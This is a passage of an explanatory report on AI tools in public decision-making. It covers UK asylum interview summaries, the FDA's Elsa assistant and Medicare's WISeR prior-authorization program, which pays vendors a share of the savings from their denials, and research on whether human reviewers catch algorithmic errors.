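Claimants may correct the interview record, but they don't see the AI summary, even though they could immediately spot a serious omission in it. The Home Office also doesn't tell them that it used AI.

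*Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found inadequate safeguards against inaccurate summaries and no adequate assessment of their effect on decisions. According to EIN, the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions made with the tools, though no court appears to have ruled on the tools.

The inspector may examine the Home Office's asylum tools next. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says his office asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

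Claimants can point out a missing fact on appeal, but AI summaries are reaching appeals too. Judges in the immigration tribunals have been learning to use a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot to outline and summarise cases, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The software can also comment on whether a decision addresses the matters raised in the evidence, which might help a judge notice an omission.

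### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews companies' evidence before they can sell new drugs and many medical devices. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language model assistant for its staff. Elsa's tasks include summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing plans for clinical trials and choosing sites to inspect (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). At the launch, Commissioner Marty Makary described a reviewer who used Elsa to do two or three days' work in six minutes (RAPS, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa*), but this anecdote is not evidence that the work was accurate.

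Staff soon gave a less favourable account. CNN spoke to six current and former employees, and Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees also said it invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of the people CNN interviewed said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another said the extra vigilance wasted time, Futurism reported. Elsa also lacked access to many relevant documents and could not answer basic questions, such as how many times a company had applied for approval.

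The many articles based on CNN's story don't independently confirm it. However, Medical Economics describes a separate STAT News report in which FDA reviewers also complained of invented studies and citations. These accounts are good evidence that Elsa made such errors, but they don't show how often.

The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could "hallucinate" like other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that Makary said staff did not have to use AI tools.

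Staff complaints are likely to be about false statements because those are the errors people notice. A reviewer who looks up an invented study will find that it doesn't exist. Now suppose 396 of 400 side effect reports describe nausea or headaches and four describe liver failure. A summary saying that patients mostly reported nausea and headaches would be true, but it could leave out the drug's most important safety problem, and a reviewer who relied on it wouldn't notice the omission.

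### Elsa in 2026

The FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. Staff can increasingly search the agency's data through Elsa without uploading documents to each chat. Athni reports that the agency had also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. These changes may have made the 2025 complaints out of date, especially those about missing documents.

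If Elsa searches a large collection directly, it could also omit evidence by missing an entire document. The reviewer might not know that the document existed, whereas a reviewer who uploads ten documents knows what Elsa has to work with. Athni also warns that errors could spread through the review process and that reviewers could lose skill if they work less with the original evidence. Staffing is another concern, since the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them.

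In its announcement, the FDA said that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but it gave no accuracy figures. It does not appear to have published an accuracy test of any version of Elsa. The health secretary told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, but that figure does not measure accuracy.

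Makary and Walsh have since left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still considers AI a top priority. The agency has also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

### How to test a summary tool fairly

A fair test would start with the source. Specialists would read the transcript and list the facts that could affect the decision before they saw the summary, because a person who reads the summary first may look only for what it mentions. They could then calculate two scores:

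$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{statements the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed facts in the summary}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

Suppose the protester's summary contains 20 statements, all true, and includes nine of the ten listed facts. Its accuracy is 100 percent and its coverage is 90 percent. Despite these high scores, she could lose her case if the missing fact is the visit to her parents' house.

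The test therefore also has to measure how omissions affect decisions. Experienced caseworkers could decide the same cases twice, in separate groups, once from the summary alone and once from the full transcript. A third group would need to decide from the transcript too, to show how much caseworkers normally disagree. Let $d$ be the share of cases in which an omission would lead to the wrong decision if nobody read the transcript, and $c$ the share of those cases in which the caseworker finds the missing fact in time. The share of cases that omissions cause the agency to decide wrongly is

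$$d(1-c).$$

If $d$ is 5 percent and $c$ is 80 percent, omissions will cause ten wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases. An agency can estimate $c$ only under ordinary working conditions, because people with spare time will read more of the transcript.

Caseworkers without a summary also miss details in long transcripts, and a good summary could point them out. A randomised trial could show whether the tool helps overall, as long as the Home Office left the bad summaries in and reviewers judged the decisions against the full transcripts. The sample should include many interviews with people whose first language isn't English, because Open Rights Group argues that the model is more likely to misinterpret them.

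## What happens when Medicare pays AI contractors to review treatment requests?

Private Medicare Advantage plans require advance approval, called prior authorization, for some treatments. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require it rarely. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began testing it more widely in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help review requests, and CMS pays it a share of the spending that its denials prevent. The company therefore has a financial incentive to deny requests, unlike the British caseworkers and FDA staff who use AI summaries.

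WISeR covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection. On his February trip he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the drive again about a month later.

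### From request to appeal

A doctor's office can send a request and the supporting medical records to the vendor directly, or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the vendor first checks that the patient, the provider and the treatment fall within the program, and dismisses the request if they don't. Its software and clinical staff then compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the request meets the rules, the vendor issues an approval that lasts 120 days. If not, a clinician has to review the request before the vendor can deny it. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

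As in VA's survivors' system, the software can't deny anything by itself. But in WISeR, the clinician who confirms a denial works for a company that earns money from denials and nothing from approvals.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewing clinician. The provider or patient can file a formal Medicare appeal only after the provider gives the treatment anyway and bills for it, and the regional contractor denies the claim. If nobody is willing to risk the cost of an implant, for example, there is no claim to appeal.

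Doctors can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send in the claim. The vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the provider has 45 days to supply the records. Providers can be exempted from both kinds of review for at least a year if enough of their requests are approved. The guide sets the threshold at 90 percent of at least ten requests but lets vendors choose a lower one. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a notice from the vendor in Washington State, sets it at 80 percent.

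### What a denial is worth

For a denied request, CMS pays the vendor

$$\text{payment} = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q.$$

The benchmark $B$ is the average amount Medicare recently spent in the state when a patient received the treatment, excluding the patient's own share. The discount $d$ is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. This discount keeps vendors from earning money on savings Medicare was already making. The multiplier $q$ depends on the vendor's quality score, which covers accuracy and timeliness. It is 1 for a score of at least 85 percent, 0.95 for a score from 60 to 84 percent, and 0.90 for any lower score.

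An implanted nerve stimulator is a good example because it is expensive. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) puts the average price of stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024. If Medicare was already denying 5 percent of these claims, a vendor with a good quality score would earn

$$0.25 \times \$17{,}200 \times 0.95 \times 1 = \$4{,}085$$

for a denial. With the worst possible quality score it would earn about $3,677. For approving the same request it would earn nothing.

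The vendor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS takes the money back if it has already paid. By contrast, CMS pays the regional contractors for what their reviews cost, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains, so they don't earn more by denying requests.

### When a doubtful denial still pays

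Suppose that a denial which stands is worth $\pi$ to the vendor, that the chance of a reversal is $s$, and that denying the request costs the vendor $k$ more than approving it, because of the clinician's time and any resubmissions. The vendor comes out ahead by denying whenever

$$\pi(1-s) > k.$$

If a doctor has an even chance of winning a stimulator request on a second try, and the extra work costs the vendor $200, the vendor can expect to gain about $1,840 by denying the first request. The denial would be profitable on average unless the chance of reversal were above 95 percent. Doctors and patients often don't contest denials (in Medicare Advantage they appeal about one in nine), so the real chance of reversal may be far lower, even for a request that Medicare's rules clearly support.

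For a cheaper treatment with a benchmark of $400, a denial would be worth only $95, and the vendor would lose money on it even if nobody objected. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* makes a version of this argument. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission but receive only one payment per patient for a given service, so CMS says they have a reason to decide correctly the first time. The argument holds for inexpensive injections but is much weaker for implants.

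The payment rules have other gaps. Vendors can deny a request because of a technical error or insufficient records, and the guide's conditions for payment don't exclude such denials. If the doctor's office never resubmits, the vendor can earn as much as it would for denying an unnecessary operation. If the doctor waits more than 120 days to resubmit, the vendor keeps its payment for the denial even if the new request is approved. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of any treatment the patient receives instead, so Medicare may save less than the amount used to calculate the vendor's payment.

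The quality penalty is small by comparison. If a vendor with 1,000 paid denials fell from the top quality band to the bottom, it could make up the loss with about 111 more denials of similar value. CMS can also withhold payments altogether or expel a vendor, but it has to discover the poor decisions first.

### Early results in six states

Much of what is known about the vendors comes from a public-records lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages on October 27, after about 1,000 pages in September. The October records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes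 the letters and the companies' replies. The approval rates below come from Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which cites *The Washington Post* for Texas, and from Humata's chief executive, who gave the Oklahoma figure to Think Global Health.

| State | Vendor | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Cohere Health | Approved 62% of requests at first, 84% after physician review |
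| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Approves 88% immediately |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Denied more requests than it approved in the first three months |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Planned to approve everything until its software was ready; missed an extended deadline for its portal |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February |
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters, CMS wrote in late February |

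In Texas, Cohere approved 62 of every 100 requests at first and another 22 after a physician reviewed them, so physicians approved 58 percent of the 38 requests that had not passed the first stage. If the software had recommended denying all 38, physicians disagreed with it more often than they agreed. But the software may have passed unclear requests to a person, as Humata says its own process does in Oklahoma, in which case the 22 approvals would not be evidence of software errors. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining 16 patients qualified for treatment. The total approval rate of 84 percent is lower than the rate of more than 90 percent common among Medicare Advantage plans, but this is not surprising because CMS chose the WISeR services for their history of waste.

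Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, as Cohen and Guariglia reported from the September records. This total doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. Some of the requests probably fell outside Medicare's rules, and others may have lacked documents that doctors' offices did not yet know they had to send. In March, however, CMS told Virtix that providers had received blank or incomplete decision letters, and that there were "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the program's guidance.

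The evidence of delay is much clearer. Status reports from the first months show that vendors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to be approved. Cantwell opposes WISeR and hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, but CMS later confirmed the problem. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour target.

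CMS's figures may make the process look faster than it is. The agency told members of Congress that vendors took from under a day to about three days to decide. In a June letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) objected that this seemed to leave out the wait for the tracking number a doctor needs to submit a claim. Medicare's computers can take 24 to 36 hours to create that number even when everything works.

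A delay can harm a patient even if the denial is later reversed. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington State, needed an injection for severe back pain. Virtix denied the request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. A vendor forfeits its fee in such a case but doesn't compensate the patient for the wait.

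### AI, incentives or a rushed launch?

Most of the documented delays and missing letters seem to come from the launch. CMS started WISeR six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and one of its vendors. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. The company said it would approve all requests automatically because this was "the only path available" without a postponement. Some features were still unfinished in April.

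Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained in March about long waits, including one of more than six weeks for a tracking number. The company planned to approve every request, so the delays are unlikely to have come from software rejecting too many. Automatic approval also meant that WISeR was doing nothing to stop wasteful treatment there, and that approval rates from that period can't be used to measure the AI's accuracy.

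The other companies' replies to CMS support this explanation, though the companies had an obvious interest in giving it. Zyter said it joined about a month later than the rest and that its problems "were technical in nature". Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. The records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

There is much less evidence about errors by the AI. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented statements, and the list of released records on EFF's case page includes no such test. An anonymous engineer at one of the vendors told Think Global Health that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with the agency's guide. Others have not confirmed his account. Even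 simple text analysis can make consequential mistakes, such as missing a note that physical therapy had failed when the coverage rule requires one.

CMS published the payment formula, so the incentive to deny is certain, but its effect on decisions is unclear. All six companies work under the same payment rules, yet Humata says it approves 88 percent of requests immediately, while Virtix denied more than half. The incentive alone can't explain Virtix's high denial rate, though it could still have made every vendor somewhat stricter. The states also differ in the treatments doctors request, which may account for some of the gap.

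CMS could test whether the payments influence vendors' decisions. If they do, wrongful denials should be more common for expensive implants than for cheap injections, where a doubtful denial may earn the vendor less than it costs. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of denials and approvals without knowing what the vendor had decided. A careless vendor would wrongly approve some requests and wrongly deny others, but one that followed the incentive would make more wrongful denials. CMS says it will regularly audit the vendors' decisions. In their June letter, House Democrats asked when CMS would publish the first audit and requested appeal and reversal rates for each state. CMS does not appear to have published the audit or the rates.

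### The case for WISeR

CMS argues that traditional Medicare already creates a bad incentive by paying doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. A vendor that profits from denials and a clinic that profits from procedures both have a financial stake in whether a treatment is approved. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments in the program, rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and the health department's inspector general has reported unusual billing patterns and several cases of fraud. Unnecessary procedures can waste money and injure patients, for instance by causing infections.

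CMS says the program leaves coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies and any service where a delay would pose a substantial risk. The agency also cites its audits, patients' appeal rights, and the requirement that a clinician review every denial. That last safeguard works only if clinicians examine the records themselves and don't simply accept the software's recommendation.

CMS also expected AI to speed up reviews. Its notice creating WISeR, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), cites Medicare Advantage plans that could approve some requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear. This is a good argument for letting software approve simple cases, but it doesn't explain why vendors should receive a share of the savings from denials. CMS could have paid them for each review regardless of the outcome.

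KFF expects the program's first-year impact to be modest. Of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in the six states, about 207,500 received a service subject to review in 2024. Nationally, these services made up 5.3 percent of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services (Part B), or $12.3 billion, and skin substitutes accounted for 83 percent of that. On the day WISeR began, CMS also introduced a much lower fixed national price for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent. At 2024 volumes, the lower price would reduce the $12.3 billion to about $3 billion even if no requests were denied.

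The price cut also changes the vendors' incentives. CMS adjusts its benchmarks to current prices, so denying a skin substitute should now earn a vendor far less than it would have at 2024 prices. Vendors probably earn the most by denying implants and other procedures that still cost Medicare thousands of dollars.

In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services to the program in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. A three-week wait for approval would be much more dangerous for a cancer patient than for most people who need a steroid injection.

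### The fight to stop it

In September 2025, before WISeR began, the House Appropriations Committee voted to withhold its funding, but the final spending law did not include that restriction. EFF requested CMS's records on January 29, 2026 and sued in March, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). CMS is still producing documents in response.

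Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the notice that created WISeR was legally a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to cancel it. The health department, which includes CMS, had not sent the notice because it considered the notice guidance rather than a rule. GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026, finding that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and hospitals and could affect the outcome of their claims, even though the coverage criteria had not changed. GAO did not examine whether the vendors' decisions were accurate.

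The finding allowed opponents to seek a Senate vote that a filibuster could not block. On July 16, the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. The House had not acted on a similar resolution by late July, according to WEDI (2026). A repeal passed by both chambers would still have needed the president's signature.

In its one notable retreat, CMS postponed review of two services that it had planned to include in 2026: deep brain stimulation, used for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and a minimally invasive procedure for narrowing of the spine. It cited "operational readiness" rather than criticism. Together the two services account for less than 1 percent of spending on the services that KFF analysed, so the delay matters mainly to the patients who need them.

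In June 2026, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee again approved a ban on funding WISeR and any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and a temporary spending law has kept WISeR running. The law expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to add a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

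## Do human reviewers catch the errors of an AI assistant?

A clinician must confirm every denial in WISeR, an employee decides every VA disability claim, and a referee approves each of Nevada's draft rulings. These safeguards work only if the reviewer notices the software's errors and leaves its correct output alone.

Reviewers can over-rely on an AI assistant by accepting wrong output, often because of automation bias, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct output. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The aim of review is selective reliance, in which the reviewer accepts the correct output and changes the rest.

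### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose a tool gets a share $e$ of cases wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share $c$ of those errors, but also wrongly changes a share $f$ of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

If the tool gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 50. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 3 percent of the 900 correct outputs, that adds 27 errors, for a total of 77. If the reviewer wrongly changes 6 percent, that adds 54, and the total of 104 is higher than the 100 errors there would be without review.

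| Tool's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 3% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 50% | 3% | 3.9% |

In the last row, the tool is much better but the reviewer is the same, and review nearly doubles the error rate. Review helps only if

$$f < \frac{ec}{1-e}.$$

If a reviewer catches half the errors, the limit on $f$ is about 5.6 percent when the tool errs in 10 percent of cases, but only 1 percent when it errs in 2 percent. Reviewers therefore have to become more reluctant to change a tool's output as the tool improves. They may do so without being told, since people tend to rely more on systems they have seen perform well. But a reviewer who trusts the tool more will probably also catch fewer of its remaining errors.

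The formula gives all errors equal weight. An agency that worries most about wrongful denials could accept a higher total error rate if review prevented enough of those denials. An error rate of 7.7 percent after review is a poor result if unaided adjudicators would get only 5 percent of the same cases wrong.

### Dutch experiments with misleading advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

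Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the experiments. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment were, if anything, warier of the algorithm. When the score conflicted with the other evidence, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm's score and 8.6 percent followed the expert's.

This is good evidence that officials don't automatically defer to a computer, but the task was easier than most casework. The contrary evidence was in front of the participants, so they didn't have to search a long file for it. They also weren't working through a queue of real cases.

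Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. This differs from selective reliance, which depends on whether the advice is right. In the second experiment, participants followed a low score 12.3 percent of the time when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and 8.6 percent of the time otherwise. Selective adherence was about equal for algorithmic and human advice.

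The evidence for selective adherence is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test ($p = 0.04$), and it did not appear among the civil servants. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which was recent at the time, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a test of reviewers in real casework. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that uses administrative records about the people involved to score each case's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to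 close the case without investigating.

A glitch then made some scores wrong, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real information. Because the county disclosed the problem, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) was able to compare workers' decisions with both the score they saw and the score they should have seen.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71 percent. They investigated about 45 percent of all cases both before and after.

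The reviewers overrode the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the other 43 percent of mistaken labels, although every override needed a supervisor's approval.

The workers were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. The workers were much less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

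The 43 percent is not the catch rate $c$ in the formula, because a mistaken label means only that the model should have shown a lower score. Some of those children may still have needed help. Workers were also meant to treat the score as only one consideration, so they could have good reasons to close a case even when its label was correct.

An alarming call could also lead to an investigation even if the workers didn't realise the score was wrong, because they had the information from the call and could look up the family's records themselves. This protected individual children but did not fix the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed the information behind each score.

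Other officials have been less even-handed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high but follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenders. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of this in Allegheny County, where investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children.

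### What an override rate can show

An agency can easily count how often its staff change a tool's recommendations, but this override rate is hard to interpret. In the notation above, it is

$$ec + (1-e)f.$$

Suppose the tool errs in 10 percent of cases and the reviewer overrides it in 9 percent. The final error rate could be anywhere from 1 percent, if every override corrects an error, to 19 percent, if every override replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

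Changes in the override rate over time are ambiguous too. If a tool errs in 10 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct outputs will override 7.7 percent of cases. If the tool's error rate falls to 5 percent, the override rate and the error rate after review will both drop to about 5.4 percent. But if the tool stays the same and the reviewer catches only 27 percent of its errors, the override rate will also drop to 5.4 percent, while the error rate after review will rise to 10 percent.

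Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Part of the information came from a computer-based interview with questions that sounded open-ended but had fixed answers. For example, the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.

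A clerk who expected the software to assign the wrong profile could have chosen a different answer from the list, and the records would have shown no override. A clerk could also have left a wrong profile in place because there was no clear standard for challenging it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that Polish law listed the three profiles and the help available in each, but not the rules for assigning people to them, which existed only in the software.

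*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concludes from a study of the Polish system that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how frontline staff oversee an algorithm. Staff in two offices could therefore override the same software at very different rates, even if it made the same mistakes in both.

### From scores to drafts

The Dutch and Allegheny studies involved predictions that a person could quickly compare with other evidence. A language model usually gives the reviewer a whole document, which can contain several errors along with persuasive arguments for them. The randomised trial in Colorado is the most comparable test of a language model in benefits work, but it measured which questionnaires reviewers preferred, so it can't provide values for $c$ or $f$.

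Afane and colleagues found that language models usually rule on unemployment claims even when critical facts are missing. People can sometimes override a system's errors even when it doesn't clearly signal its uncertainty, contrary to what Afane and colleagues argue. Allegheny's tool displayed only a score, and some workers still overrode it when it was wrong. But those workers had their own information about the case. A reviewer who knows only what is in the AI's draft would benefit much more from a list of missing facts.

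More explanation may not help. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if Allegheny's tool had shown its inputs, workers might have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records. They cite research in which explanations misled users, and a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. A language model's drafts include long explanations by default, so they may carry the same risk.

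### Why some reviewers do better than others

Independent information is probably the most important difference. The Dutch participants saw evidence that contradicted the prediction, and the Allegheny workers had information from the call and the county's records. A caseworker who reads only an AI summary has nothing to compare it with. Reviewers also need to know enough to use the information. The patent searchers' expertise, for example, helped correct the software's bias.

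Such expertise takes a long time to acquire. Afane and colleagues describe a claims processor in California who kept referring questions to senior colleagues because, he said, "I've only been here 17 years." Allegheny's workers had learned to assess cases before they had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If new staff learn the job by approving an AI's drafts, an agency could have good reviewers for several years and then gradually lose them.

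Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues also links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks. Reviewers at VA work under production quotas, and a reviewer with ten minutes for a long file will probably approve a plausible draft. The Dutch experiments and the Colorado trial had no backlog, so their participants may have been more careful than the same people would be at work.

In earlier experiments, people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. But many agencies ask for a justification only when someone disagrees with the software, which can discourage reviewers from overriding it. In Allegheny County, workers could accept a mandatory label on their own but had to persuade a supervisor to override it. Part of the rise in investigations may have come from the extra effort of disagreeing rather than from trust in the score. An agency could reduce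 this imbalance by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of the outputs they accept.

Reviewers can learn when to rely on a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. In child welfare, an investigation shows whether a family needed services, but the county learns much less about a family it never visits. Benefits adjudicators often hear nothing more about a case unless someone appeals. When people see a tool repeat a mistake, they rely on it less, which can be an overreaction if the mistake affects only one kind of case.

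The kind of task may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as working out what is wrong with an aircraft, where a person could find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. Adjudication includes both. An employer either reported certain wages or did not, but whether a disabled person could keep a job is partly a prediction. A reviewer might therefore accept a mistaken wage record too easily and distrust a sound estimate of someone's ability to work.

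### Does requiring human review make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Algorithms used by governments can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
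2. Policies respond by allowing an agency to use such an algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.
4. The policies therefore leave the algorithm's faults in place while making it seem safe, and they help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

The first step is hard to dispute after Michigan and the Netherlands, and the second still describes current policy. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US proposals for AI in government, and calls the idea "politically reassuring".

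Workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors, so the third step is too strong if it means that people never catch them. But Green needs only the weaker claim that a policy can't assume the reviewer will catch enough of them, and the available evidence supports it. Even under favourable conditions, Allegheny's workers followed more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. And as the formula shows, a reviewer who catches half of a tool's errors can still make its results worse.

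The fourth step is partly a claim about politics and is the hardest to establish. Agencies do use human review to reassure people. VA officials told Congress that their evidence tool cannot deny a claim, and CMS lists clinician review among WISeR's safeguards. But this doesn't show that either agency would have given up its software if it couldn't have promised human review. Michigan deliberately removed its staff from fraud decisions and used the software anyway. In a case like Michigan's, requiring human review could have prevented some of the harm, even if the reviewers were mediocre.

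If a caseworker approves 40 AI drafts a day and one of them wrongly denies a benefit, the agency can blame the caseworker for not reading it properly. But the agency chose the tool, the caseload and the time allowed for each case. A rule that requires only a human signature puts the blame on the person with the least control over these choices.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the tool. This would move the burden of proof from the reviewer to the agency. For a drafting tool, the agency might have to measure $c$ and $f$ in a trial.

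One objection is that institutional oversight could become a formality too. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had an office for quality review and published its results for years without measurably improving the Board's decisions. Public approval could also be a formality if the documents are too technical for most people to follow. A second objection is that testing takes time. If a tool is better than overworked staff, every month of delay means more wrong decisions and longer waits. That is a good reason to test tools quickly on old cases, but skipping the test would leave nobody knowing whether the tool is better.

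### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most detailed recent guidance for benefits agencies comes from Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. They acknowledge that existing research doesn't establish which oversight techniques work in benefits delivery. But early in the report they state that human oversight improves the outcomes of AI systems, citing Green, who argues nearly the opposite.

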